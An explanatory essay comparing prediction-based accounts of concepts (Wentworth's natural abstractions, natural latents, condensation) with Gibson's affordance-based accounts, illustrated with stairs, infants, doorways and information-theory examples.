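# Affordances and prediction: do concepts come from what an agent can do or from what it can foresee?

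## What does it mean to say that concepts come from prediction, or from action?

A concept groups things together. Someone with the concept of a staircase treats many structures of wood, stone and steel as one kind of thing and ignores most of their differences. Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about where such groupings come from. Some hold that minds keep the groupings that help them predict what will happen elsewhere in the world. Others, following the psychologist James Gibson or the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, hold that an animal divides up its surroundings by what it can do in them, so the divisions depend on its body and needs.

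Someone in another town who knows only that a staircase has fourteen steps, each 18 centimetres high, can work out that the upper floor is about two and a half metres above the lower one. They can also guess that a ball dropped at the top will probably end up in the hall, and that people who leave the hall by the stairs will soon appear on the landing. Knowing about the scratches on the third step or the grain of the wood would not improve any of these predictions.

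Describing the stairs by their use gives a different result, which varies with the user. As CSI Today's *One small step for man one giant leap for infantkind* (2007) reports, the psychologist Sarah Berger and colleagues interviewed the parents of 732 infants about their children's first use of stairs. By the age of 11 months, 77 per cent had climbed a flight, the great majority on hands and knees or hands and feet. They typically did not attempt to go down until about 12.5 months, and then most crawled or slid backward. So for about six weeks a typical child uses the stairs only to go up, whereas an adult uses them in both directions.

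Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what a thing or place offers a particular animal for action, for good or ill. In *The Theory of Affordances* (1979), Gibson wrote that whether steps afford stepping depends on the size of the person's legs. *The Meaningful Environment*, an earlier chapter of the same book, distinguishes a step from a brink, the edge of a cliff, by its size relative to the animal. A drop that is a step for a parent may well be a brink for a child.

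### Concepts as summaries

There is no agreed mathematics of concepts. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) compares ten candidate frameworks, including geometry, probability, logic and graphs, against thirteen things that minds do with concepts, such as sorting new cases, drawing analogies and combining concepts. None of the ten naturally supports all thirteen. The debate over whether concepts come from prediction or action is mostly about where the boundaries of concepts fall, so the information-theoretic framework is the convenient one here, because it characterises a concept by the information it preserves and the information it discards. However, Shani points out that information theory leaves the internal organisation of concepts almost entirely open, so it does not explain how people combine "spiral" and "stairs" into "spiral stairs".

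In this sense a concept is a summary that a mind keeps and uses, a function of a detailed state that keeps some of the information and drops the rest. If *x* is the full state of a staircase, down to the last splinter, then *f*(*x*) is the summary. Two staircases that differ in every splinter belong to the same group if *f* gives the same value for both. That value may be a number, such as the height of a step, or a yes or no, such as whether the object is a staircase. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), uses the example of a gear in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). A gear consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but anyone who wants to predict the gearbox needs to know only the gear's angle of rotation.

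The gear fits the prediction-based account of concepts, the view that minds keep a summary because it helps them predict other parts of the world. Goals still matter on this view. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a summary and critique of Wentworth's research programme, concedes that a summary's usefulness depends on what one needs to predict. Its example is a mouse running from a cat. The mouse could never foresee the effects of each hair's movement, because noise soon obscures them, but the cat's position and direction have steadier effects. A mouse with quite different aims would still want to know where the cat was. Much of the account's appeal rests on this claim that the same summary is useful for many goals.

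A concept is action-indexed when its boundary depends on what a given agent can do or wants to do. Doorways are a clearer example than stairs because Franchak and Adolph (2014), in *Affordances as Probabilistic Functions*, measured the boundary for individual people. They had adults walk through openings of different widths and recorded how often each person got through without turning their shoulders. Each person's success rate rose from zero to 100% as the opening widened. A narrow-shouldered woman succeeded half the time at 46.6 centimetres and a broad-shouldered man at 55.2. A 50-centimetre opening therefore counts as passable for her and impassable for him, so measuring the opening alone can't determine whether it is passable. The boundary can also change for the same person. Another woman, who squeezed through sideways, needed increasingly wide openings as her pregnancy advanced and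 could fit through narrower ones again after the birth.

In the notation above, an action-indexed concept is a function *f*ₐ(*x*), where the subscript stands for the agent. The subscript can cover the agent's aims as well as its body, so "action-indexed" is broader than "affordance". An apple still affords eating to someone who is not hungry, as the entry on affordances in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, but not to a cat. "Worth eating now" also depends on hunger, so it is action-indexed but not an affordance.

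The two ideas are compatible. A parent who knows that the baby can get up the stairs but not down can better predict where the baby will be in ten minutes. The baby's abilities set the boundary of the parent's concept, and the concept is useful because it helps the parent predict. A similar overlap appears in world models, the internal models from which an AI system can predict what follows from its actions. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sorts the internal states of such systems by the job they do, and treats predicting what will happen and representing which changes the system can control as overlapping but not interchangeable jobs. The disagreement is over which job explains the concepts that minds have.

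### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's answer favours prediction. It adds the natural abstraction hypothesis, a strong conjecture that a wide variety of minds will converge on the same set of summaries of the world. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* breaks it into three parts. First, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. Second, these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and speech. Third, many kinds of mind, whatever their internal design, learn and use roughly the same summaries. Wentworth regards the first two as questions for experiment and hopes to prove theorems about the third.

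The motive for the hypothesis comes from AI alignment. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly anyone cares about the quantum fields that make them up. Anyone who wants an AI system to respect human values therefore needs to find the system's version of "tree" or "person", if it has one. If the hypothesis is right, it would have one, and a researcher with the right mathematics could find it inside a neural network, as Wentworth says in the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). Good predictions alone don't guarantee that a system has these concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from a problem associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine: two models can agree on every observation and still differ completely in their internal structure. A system might therefore forecast human affairs very well using groupings that don't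 correspond to anything people care about.

Wentworth's favourite evidence for expecting agreement is how quickly babies learn words. A baby can more or less learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. Yet there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort all million-bit images into apples and non-apples, and a learner with no prior leaning towards any of them would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. The baby must therefore already have a short list of groupings that words are likely to refer to.

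The arithmetic is persuasive evidence that the list is short, but much weaker evidence about where the list comes from. Babies and the adults who teach them share a body plan, a set of senses and most of their needs, so a list based on human action would work just as well. *Natural Abstractions* similarly concedes that similarities among human minds are only weak evidence about minds in general. It also distinguishes the claim that many minds learn similar concepts from the claim that these concepts are functions of information that the world conserves or repeats in many places. People often conflate the two, but the first could be true even if the second is false.

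Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, defend something close to that combination, at least as an explanation of the similarities researchers have often found between how brains and artificial neural networks represent things. They attribute these similarities to overlap in senses, bodies, goals and surroundings. Where those conditions differ, they expect representations to differ too, without either being wrong. Their title borrows von Uexküll's word Umwelt, for an animal's world as made up of what it can perceive and act on. They restate the old dispute as a contrast between world models as mirrors of nature and world models as maps for action.

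### Measuring what one thing reveals about another

Talk of information that "matters far away" needs a measure. A random variable is a quantity that can take several values, each with some probability, such as the height of the steps in a house one has never visited. One bit is the amount of uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The mutual information between two random variables *X* and *Y*, written *I*(*X*;*Y*), is the number of bits by which learning *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*, on average:

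*I*(*X*;*Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*,*y*) log₂( *p*(*x*,*y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) )

The sum runs over all pairs of values. The fraction compares how often *x* and *y* occur together with how often they would if they were independent. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list the most important properties of mutual information. It is symmetric, so *X* carries as much information about *Y* as *Y* does about *X*. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. A function of *X*, such as a summary, never carries more information about *Y* than *X* itself does.

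Suppose a bag holds two bent coins, one that lands heads nine times in ten and one that lands tails nine times in ten. Someone draws a coin without looking, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about which coin it is. A single toss removes about 0.53 of that bit. It also gives about 0.32 bits of information about the second toss, since heads on the first makes heads on the second more likely. But for a person who already knows which coin was drawn, the first toss gives no information about the second, so the tosses are conditionally independent given the coin. In general, *X* and *Z* are conditionally independent given *Y* if, for anyone who knows *Y*, learning *X* leaves the probabilities for *Z* unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell give the physical example of two well-separated chunks of gas at equilibrium. Their detailed states are independent given the temperature, so one chunk gives no information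 about the other beyond the temperature.

Markov chains introduce the idea of distance between variables. Three variables form a Markov chain, *X* → *Y* → *Z*, when *X* and *Z* are independent given *Y*. Lecture notes from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, describe this as sampling *Z* using *Y* alone, without the history that led to *Y*. Xie's lecture slides, *Data-processing, Fano*, give nearly the smallest possible example, a yes-or-no variable that noise corrupts twice in succession.

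Suppose a staircase is equally likely to be steep or shallow, and people pass word of which it is along a line, each getting it wrong one time in ten. The first listener has 0.53 bits of information about the stairs, the second has 0.32, and the tenth has less than a hundredth of a bit. The first two figures match those for the coins because the two tosses form a chain that runs through the coin. The tenth listener can't recover the lost information, because processing a message never adds information about its source, a result known as the data processing inequality. But if everyone copies a written note perfectly, the whole bit arrives however long the line is. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem concerns what information survives when such a chain goes on without limit.

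### Two questions about action-indexed concepts

With these tools, we can split the dispute into two easily confused questions. The first is whether the information needed to apply an action-indexed concept reaches distant places. The second is whether anything apart from the agent singles out that concept.

The question of reach is about mutual information, and it involves the agent as much as the stairs. Suppose that steps are either low or high and climbers have either short or long legs, with all four combinations equally likely, and that only short-legged climbers on high steps fail. Whether a given person can climb a given staircase is then uncertain by about 0.81 bits. A distant observer who learns only the height of the steps gains about 0.31 bits, while one who also learns the person's leg length gains all 0.81. So the relevant facts about bodies, and for some concepts about wants,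 must reach the observer along with facts about the stairs.

A person can have all the relevant information and still have no reason to divide it into one set of concepts rather than another. Suppose there are eight equally likely step heights, from 10 to 45 centimetres in steps of five. An observer who knows the exact height has three bits of information and can answer any yes-or-no question about height. There are seven places to draw a line between lower and higher steps. The infant's climbing limit falls at one and the adult's at another, but the observer has the same three bits wherever the line is drawn. Something other than the infant may mark the infant's line, such as a gap in the heights that occur, or a change at that height in what happens elsewhere. Builders may have left such a mark at the adult's line, because they make stairs for adult legs. Or perhaps only someone who already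 had the climber in mind would draw the line there.

Wentworth's hope for alignment requires more than that the relevant information reach a predictor. If only the agent singles out the concept, a good predictor with that information could learn the concept from anyone who pointed it out, but would have no particular reason to form it unprompted. A researcher who searched such a system for a ready-made human concept might find only the information needed to construct one.

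## Which information survives a long journey, and why build concepts from it?

Wentworth's argument for prediction starts from the physical fact that things act directly only on their neighbours, so an influence that ends up far away has to pass through everything in between. The heat of a toaster reaches a thermometer across the kitchen through layer after layer of air. If you knew everything that happened in one complete layer, knowing about the toaster as well wouldn't help you predict events further out. Statisticians call such a layer a Markov blanket. Nested blankets form a Markov chain, *M*₀ → *M*₁ → *M*₂ → …, in which *M*₀ is the toaster and each later variable is the state of the next layer out.

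Distance along the chain is measured in steps, each of which can introduce errors. Physical distance matters much less. Starlight crosses light years of nearly empty space almost unaltered, while a rumour whispered from person to person may be garbled before it reaches the end of a dinner table.

### The Telephone Theorem

By the data processing inequality, the mutual information *I*(*M*₀;*M*ₙ) between the source and the *n*th layer can't rise as *n* grows. It can't fall below zero either, so it must approach a limit, and the loss at each step must shrink towards zero. A late layer therefore passes on almost all the information it still carries about the source. Information that loses a fixed fraction at every step is gone by then. The limit is zero for the error-prone line of listeners and the whole bit for the perfectly copied note. Wentworth named the result after the party game telephone,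 in which players whisper a message down a line. The words usually get scrambled, but the last player may still know roughly how long the message was.

A precise statement needs a name for what a layer reveals about the source. Let

*f*ₙ(*m*) = *P*(*M*₀ | *M*ₙ = *m*)

be the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the possible states of the source after learning that layer *n* is in state *m*. This function is a summary that keeps everything in the layer that bears on the source. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who wrote *Natural Abstractions*, proved the theorem formally for any Markov chain whose variables are either discrete or have a probability density. In their version, the sequence *f*₁(*M*₁), *f*₂(*M*₂), … converges in probability to some random variable *f*∞. That is, for any tolerance one cares to set, the chance that *f*ₙ(*M*ₙ) differs from *f*∞ by more than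 the tolerance goes to zero.

The proof compares two neighbouring layers. The information lost between them equals *I*(*M*₀;*M*ₙ | *M*ₙ₊₁), which is what layer *n* could still add for someone who already knew layer *n*+1. Late in the chain this is close to zero. In the other direction the chain itself guarantees that someone who knows layer *n* gains nothing from layer *n*+1. So predictions about the source from layer *n*, from layer *n*+1 and from both together nearly coincide:

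*f*ₙ(*M*ₙ) ≈ *f*ₙ₊₁(*M*ₙ₊₁)

The same reasoning works for any two late layers, however far apart, because the total remaining loss also shrinks to zero. Wentworth calls the equation a deterministic constraint when its two sides are exactly equal, meaning that one can compute the same quantity from either layer. Information can pass between layers without loss only through constraints of this kind.

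### A box of gas and a pile of string

For a sealed, insulated box of gas, the layers can be moments in time, with each *M*ₙ a snapshot of every molecule. The molecules collide chaotically, and tiny random disturbances grow until an old snapshot contains no information about where any particular molecule is now. But the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box are the same in every snapshot. Someone who wants to predict the state of the gas tomorrow can keep those three numbers, work out the temperature and pressure from them, and discard the rest of the snapshot, which for a litre of air describes more than 10²² molecules.

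The example depends on the random disturbances. If the molecules followed Newton's laws exactly and nothing disturbed them, each snapshot would determine all the others, and no information would disappear. The list is short because of physics, while the theorem explains why conserved quantities belong on it.

Wentworth's other example has no exactly conserved quantity. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, then throws the first away. They cut two new pieces to match each of those, throw the old ones away, and keep repeating the process. Each cut has an independent random error, typically about a centimetre. The errors build up along any single line of copies, and after a hundred rounds a string typically differs from the original length by ten centimetres.

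The average length of all the strings does much better. After *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ strings, and because errors in different strings partly cancel, the latest round adds a variance of only 1/2ⁿ to the average. The total after *n* rounds is

1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ

in square centimetres. The typical error of the average is thus 0.71 centimetres after one round and 0.87 after two, and it never exceeds one centimetre. However long the process continues, the average is at least as good a guide to the original as a single direct copy. The averages of two successive generations never match exactly, but they come closer and closer, which is all that the theorem requires. Wentworth suspects that every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit works by averaging away independent errors in this manner, but has no proof. Builders who copied the stairs they grew up with, each with small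 mistakes, would preserve a customary step height in much the same way, provided that the number of staircases kept growing.

One reason to build concepts from well-preserved quantities is that there is little else to build them from. A mind is far smaller than the world around it, so it has to discard nearly all the detail. Most of what it might want to predict lies many steps away from any given thing, and only well-preserved quantities make a difference over that many steps. Wentworth believes that most of the summaries people use are of this sort.

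### From distance to redundancy

One can nest blankets in many ways, such as outward from a toaster, along the rim of a gear or forward in time. Each choice defines "far away" differently and may yield a different summary. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth tried to remove this dependence on the choice of nesting. Information that reaches the hundredth layer must be readable from every layer before it, so there are many copies of it. One can look for these copies directly and leave distance out of the definition.

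For example, someone who observes any small patch of the gear from the previous section can work out how fast the whole gear is turning, and from that predict the motion of every other patch. The idea of redundancy also applies to kinds of thing, which are awkward to describe in terms of distance. A person can learn from almost any pencil that pencils tend to be graphite inside wood, and apply this to pencils they have never seen.

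Wentworth's formal test for redundancy repeatedly resamples a set of variables. Each step picks one variable at random, erases its value, and draws a new one from its probability distribution given the values of the other variables. The information about the original values that remains after many steps is redundant.

Suppose the variables are a coin toss and a written record of it, and someone repeatedly erases each in turn and restores it from the other. If the record is always right, the original result lasts for ever. If the record is wrong one time in ten, each round has nearly a one-in-five chance of changing the result, and after a hundred steps hardly any information about the original toss remains.

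In larger systems, redundancy is a matter of degree. Suppose the variables are the length of a stick and *n* independent measurements of it, each with a typical error σ. Each round of erasing and redrawing shifts the length by about σ/√*n* in a random direction, so after *t* rounds it has drifted by about σ√(*t*/*n*). With ten thousand measurements, the drift takes about ten thousand rounds to reach the typical error of one measurement, and the length would last forever only if there were infinitely many measurements.

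Wentworth then argued that distant parts of a system are independent given its redundant information, no matter how one nests the blankets. A single summary would then work for every direction. But the argument relied on another theorem, that interactions remain local when one holds the redundant information fixed. Wentworth later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof of that theorem was wrong and that the theorem might be false.

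### Natural latents

Wentworth's more recent work with Lorell needs neither blankets nor resampling. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations although nobody observes it directly, such as which of the two bent coins someone drew from the bag. For two observations *X*₁ and *X*₂, Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
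- Redundancy: *X*₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is *X*₂ alone.

If each observation is a single toss, the bent coins meet the first condition but not the second. The tosses are independent once we know which coin it is, but one toss still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin's identity. If each observation is a run of nine tosses, less than 0.01 bits remain, so the coin's identity is very nearly a natural latent. Grouping observations often has this effect.

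The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Let *R* be a quantity that one can compute from *X*₁ alone or from *X*₂ alone, and let Λ be a mediator, so that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ. Then, given Λ, the value of *R* computed from *X*₁ is independent of the value computed from *X*₂. But these two values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it has just one possible value. Λ therefore determines *R*. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so it is the smallest possible mediator and the largest possible redundant quantity.

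Wentworth and Lorell apply this to translation. Suppose Alice and Bob have each built a model of the same two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, without knowing which one he uses. She can have it if and only if her variable is natural. If it is natural, Bob's variable determines it, because his is a mediator. The condition is necessary because Bob might have used *X*₁ itself as his latent variable, which trivially accounts for everything *X*₁ shares with *X*₂, or he might have used *X*₂. Alice's variable therefore has to be computable from either observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

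The guarantee requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probabilities to the observations and to divide them into *X*₁ and *X*₂ in the same way. Each must also use latent variables that explain all of the dependence between *X*₁ and *X*₂. Even then, Bob's variable may contain a great deal that Alice's doesn't.

The theorem tolerates small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and tosses it another 1,000 times. Someone who sees only the second batch is uncertain about the majority in the first by just 0.058 bits on average. The theorem guarantees that someone who knew the bias would be uncertain about that majority by no more than about 0.12 bits.

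Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if the two observations are independent given some quantity that each observation determines on its own. Wentworth and Lorell expect approximate ones in cases like gases and dice, but people have to check case by case whether everyday concepts satisfy the conditions. Wentworth has acknowledged that the strict form of redundancy is too demanding for a concept like "dog", since nobody can recognise a dog from a single atom.

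### The critique by Chan, Lang and Jenner

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner accept the Telephone Theorem but think it supports much less than Wentworth first thought. Wentworth had described the first part of the natural abstraction hypothesis as "basically proven". This part claims that information that travels far fits into a small summary. He noted that the proofs did not yet address the summary's dimension, which is roughly the number of quantities in it. Chan, Lang and Jenner object that the summary's size is exactly what the claim is about.

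The theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary that survives over long distances. A row of computers that copies a terabyte of files without error satisfies the theorem, and the summary is then the whole terabyte. Wentworth conceded the point and admitted to having been overexcited. Wentworth had expected, based on intuitions from physics, that "deterministic" would in practice imply "low-dimensional", but in hindsight thought this was arguably not true in general.

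Another objection is that the theorem concerns an infinite limit, whereas people use concepts at ordinary distances. A gear's rotation matters to someone standing a few feet away, even if noise has wiped out all trace of it in another galaxy. In the line of listeners, if each gets the message wrong only one time in a thousand, the hundredth listener still has more than half a bit of information about the staircase, and the thousandth has about a hundredth of a bit. The limit is zero, as it was with an error rate of one in ten, but the two cases are very different for anyone within a hundred steps. Wentworth agreed with this objection too, and later said that the finite case had turned out harder than expected. The 2025 theorems on natural latents partly answer it, since they apply to two finite observations with a known margin of error. They rely on the choice of observations instead of distance.

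There is a further objection to that choice. Two particles might sit close together, either both to the left of a mark or both to the right. The position of either particle shows which side they are on, so the side is redundant information. Physicists also use an equally good description of the same pair, which gives its midpoint and the gap between the particles. The midpoint shows the side but the gap gives no information about it, so the side is no longer redundant.

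Wentworth replied that the local structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to divide it up. In this view, variables that mix the states of distant patches of space are unnatural, but it doesn't matter how the inside of each patch is described. One critic answered that a centre of mass seems a reasonable variable even though it mixes many particles, and that a long series of local changes can add up to a non-local change.

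I think Wentworth's reply works better for lumps of matter than for relations between an animal and its surroundings.

If the two observations are the stairs and the child, the success of the climb depends on both, and neither alone is generally enough to determine it, so "climbable for this child" fails the redundancy condition. Locality also permits choosing a film of the attempt and a witness's account of it as the two observations. Each of these reveals the outcome, so the condition holds.

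### Condensation

The theorems discussed so far also treat all redundant information as a single lump. A gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, but so is any weighted sum of the two, and the mathematics doesn't single out speed and temperature as the separate concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, addresses how information should be divided into pieces.

Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerk fetches every notebook whose label mentions any of the visitor's questions, and the aim is to keep the total amount of text fetched as small as possible. One heavily compressed notebook would save paper, but the clerk would have to fetch all of it every time. Separate notebooks for each question would repeat whatever the answers have in common. The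 clerk fetches less when shared material has its own notebooks, labelled with all the questions it helps to answer.

Kirchner's *Elementary Condensation* (2026) gives a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then cat or dog if the topic is animals, and hammer or saw if it is tools. Each word carries two bits, but any two words together carry only three, because they share the topic. Answering a question about two words takes four bits if the words are stored separately, but only three, the minimum, if the topic is stored once with one further bit for each word. A condensation is perfect when every possible set of questions needs only the minimum number of bits.

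Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations agree in the following sense. For any group of questions, the notebooks whose labels include every question in the group in one condensation determine the contents of the matching notebooks in the other. *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, with one shared notebook and a private one for each observation. Perfect condensation has similarly strict requirements, since every shared item must be readable from any single answer it contributes to, as the topic is from any one word. The theorem has a version for imperfect condensations, but Demski points out that some sets of questions don't allow even an approximately perfect one.

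There is still little evidence from real systems. Kirchner scored features extracted from small language models, up to the size of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. On the openings of children's stories, a method that looks for rarely active features did best. On a task where the shared information was which of 50 words had come first, a method that looks for the broadest directions of variation did best. On random passages of web text, no method found much shared information, which Kirchner attributes to using word positions as the observations. Kirchner has not tested whether two good condensations of the same data agree, which matters most for convergence.

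Two people may also agree in a looser sense, without sharing a vocabulary. In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers a random walk, a path in which each step goes up or down at random. Two people could summarise it by recording its position at different moments. Their variables would not match one to one, but each of one person's variables could be estimated fairly well from a few of the other's. Eisenstat hopes for theorems that cover such cases.

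### From what is available to what an agent represents

These results concern information that an agent could have, but they don't establish that it will represent that information. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument that it often will. A system that predicts some observations from others through a narrow channel has a reason to store the smallest mediator, and one that can't rely on any single input has a reason to track the largest redundant quantity. Where natural latents exist, both of these are natural latents. Proving that agents will represent them would require what Wentworth calls a selection theorem, a result showing that evolution or training under certain pressures produces systems with a certain property. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner found no such theorem for natural abstractions.

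Information can also be available in the mathematical sense and useless in practice. A well-encrypted message may determine the original completely, so the mutual information between them is as high as it can be, yet no one without the key can feasibly read it. Mutual information doesn't measure the work needed to extract an answer. Condensation also ignores that work, since it counts only the text a clerk fetches and not the thinking the clerk does with it.

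Condensation takes an agent's interests into account at the start, in the choice of given variables. Demski recommends reading these variables as "questions of interest to us", and *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) defines relevance in relation to them. Two agents who condense well will share concepts if they begin with the same questions, but the theory does not cover where those questions come from. According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective and prefers to think in terms of what agents have in common, although the mathematics of condensation still yields a correct set of latent variables once the questions are fixed.

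Suppose two people photograph the same staircase, whose steps have one of the eight equally likely heights from the previous section. The exact height is readable from each photograph, and the pictures have nothing else in common. The height is then a natural latent and contains three bits of information. "Low enough for this infant" is a yes-or-no distinction, so it leaves at least two of those bits unexplained, as would a cutoff at any other height. Someone predicting one photograph from the other would keep the exact height. An infant at the foot of the stairs could manage with one bit, and the Telephone Theorem gives no reason to prefer the infant's cutoff to the other six possible cutoffs.

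## What is an affordance, and can concepts be built from affordances?

Gibson proposed that people normally see what an object affords and seldom notice its separate qualities, such as its colour, shape and size, though they can pick these out when an experimenter asks. Psychologists of the time generally assumed that people perceive an object by picking out those qualities. In Gibson's view, an infant notices what a thing is good for before noticing its colour or form.

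The ground is Gibson's main example. A surface supports a standing animal if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. A physicist could measure all four properties in standard units, but Gibson argued that they have to be measured relative to the animal to determine what the surface affords. The surface of a pond, for example, will hold up a water bug but not a dog. A surface with these properties that is also about knee-high affords sitting, whether it is a stool or a ledge of rock. A child needs a lower seat than an adult because a child's knees are lower.

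The same goes for grasping. A hand can grasp an object only if two of the object's opposite sides are closer together than the hand can span. In Gibson's example, a person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. Suppose an adult's hand spans eight inches and a child's spans four. The ten-inch cube is 1.25 times the adult's span and the five-inch cube is 1.25 times the child's, so the child can no more grasp the smaller cube than the adult can grasp the larger one.

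For both people, the cube is graspable when *w*/*s* < 1, where *w* is the width of the cube and *s* is the span of the person's hand. Anyone who knows both lengths can apply this rule, including someone with no hands, but people compare cubes with hands only because they grasp things.

### The postbox

Kurt Koffka, a Gestalt psychologist, wrote in 1935 that things seem to tell people what to do with them. Fruit invites eating, and a postbox invites people to post letters. Physics does not describe such invitations, so Koffka located them in experience. He distinguished the physical postbox from the postbox as someone experiences it, which gets its attraction from that person's needs. The postbox therefore invites posting only when that person has a letter to send.

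Gibson agreed that the postbox's attraction comes and goes, but he denied that its usefulness does too. People with nothing to post still know what a postbox is for, and Gibson thought that everyone over the age of six also knows where the nearest one is. They can set off in the right direction as soon as they write a letter, so the need to post it can't have produced that knowledge. For Gibson there is only one postbox, the real one, and it affords letter-posting to any letter-writer in a community with a postal service.

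Later ecological psychologists have a separate word for the attraction. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they use "invitations" for the few affordances that a person notices and that are relevant to them at the moment. For example, a phone affords being thrown across the room, but that affordance is rarely an invitation.

An affordance therefore depends on an animal's body and way of life but not on its current wishes. This makes Gibson more of a realist than the emphasis on the animal might suggest. For example, whether a hand can grasp a cube depends on the hand's span and the cube's width, and a bystander can measure both with a ruler. People can also be wrong about affordances. Gibson describes someone who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. The door afforded collision, although the person perceived it as affording passage. Similarly,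 a substance can nourish or poison an animal whether or not the animal enjoys eating it.

Gibson called affordances in a sense objective, real and physical, though he wrote in the same passage that an affordance is neither an objective property nor a subjective one, "or it is both if you like". The chapter also supports a realist reading by rejecting the idea that each species lives in a private world. In *The Meaningful Environment*, Gibson argued that animals discover the meanings of things and don't have to impose them.

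The postbox is a harder case for the realist than the cube. If the postal service closes, the same person can no longer use the same iron box to post a letter. The affordance therefore depends on what many other people believe and do, though still not on the wishes of the person standing in front of the box.

Sepúlveda-Pedro (2021), in *In the Pursuit of an Ecological and Enactive Theory of Affordances*, argues that realism of this kind leaves out too much. The objection comes from the enactive approach, which explains minds by the way living bodies maintain themselves. A robot to which nothing matters could still exploit the possibilities around it very efficiently, and so satisfy a definition that mentions only skills and surroundings. For a living creature, an apple is edible partly because its body needs the nutrients. Gibson could accept much of this, since a lasting need for food is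 part of an animal's way of life, whereas passing hunger is not. The two sides would still disagree about whether an animal's feelings help determine what things afford, and Gibson would say they don't.

### A crevice without lizards

In *Perceiving Potentiality*, Vetter calls Gibson "somewhat evasive" about what exactly an affordance is. Gibson's successors have offered several definitions, which differ on whether an affordance exists when no animal is around. Suppose a rock has a crevice two centimetres wide, where a slightly narrower lizard can hide from hawks. The definitions differ on whether the crevice still affords hiding when there is no lizard around.

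Turvey, Shaw and colleagues (1981), in *Ecological Laws of Perceiving and Acting*, define an affordance as a disposition, a property that shows only under the right conditions. Salt, for example, is soluble even when it is dry. Dispositions come in pairs, so salt can dissolve only because water can dissolve it. Similarly, a crevice affords entry to a lizard if some of its properties, such as its width, complement certain properties of the lizard. Turvey and colleagues call the lizard's half of this pair an "effectivity". Most experimental work on affordances builds on this definition.

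When the lizard is elsewhere, the crevice still affords hiding, just as the salt in the jar is still soluble. But for Turvey and colleagues, affordances exist only together with living things. Before there were animals, the crevice had the same width and would have admitted any narrower object, but in their view this was an ordinary physical disposition and not yet an affordance. *Chemero 2009 chapter 7 affordances etc* (2011), a blog post that defends their view, argues that this is not a serious problem because the physical properties that underlie the affordance were there before the animals and persist when the animals leave.

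Edward Reed, who had co-written the 1981 paper, later described affordances as resources that drive natural selection. Lizards that can fit into crevices escape more hawks and leave more offspring, so over many generations the crevices influence how the lizards evolve. The crevices have to exist before this can happen, so a crevice is a resource even when no animal uses it. Gibson similarly thought that the world may contain niches that no animal has yet occupied. *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a close reading of the chapter on the same blog, concludes that for Gibson too, affordances must be older than the animals that evolved to use them.

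Anthony Chemero instead defines an affordance as a relation between an animal's abilities and features of its situation. One of his reasons is that abilities can fail. A person who can climb stairs sometimes trips on them, whereas salt always dissolves when the conditions are right. In Franchak and Adolph's doorway experiments, people at the edge of their ability likewise got through the same opening on some attempts but not others. Because a relation requires both of the things it relates, the affordance would disappear if every animal able to use the crevice died out. It would remain if the lizards only left the rock, because Chemero requires only that such animals exist. Thomas Stoffregen goes further in *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* (2003), arguing that an affordance belongs to the animal and its environment together, not to either alone.

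Much of this dispute is about when to start using the word "affordance". Everyone involved could agree on how wide the crevice and the lizard are, and on what would happen if the lizard ran for cover. Heras-Escribano has defended a version of the dispositional view that makes this explicit. As Sepúlveda–Pedro summarises it, calling something an affordance licenses us to draw conclusions about how the animal and its surroundings will interact. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle called such a licence an "inference ticket".

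The definitions differ on whether anything apart from the agent singles out the category. For Turvey and Chemero, "wide enough to hide in" has no boundary until someone specifies the animal. Under Reed's definition, the boundary seems to exist already, but so do too many others, since crevices one, three or thirty centimetres wide would each shelter some possible animal. Gibson wrote of the "unlimited possibilities" of the environment before animals. If they are unlimited, then even though they are real, the two-centimetre boundary is no more special than any other until lizards of about that width move in.

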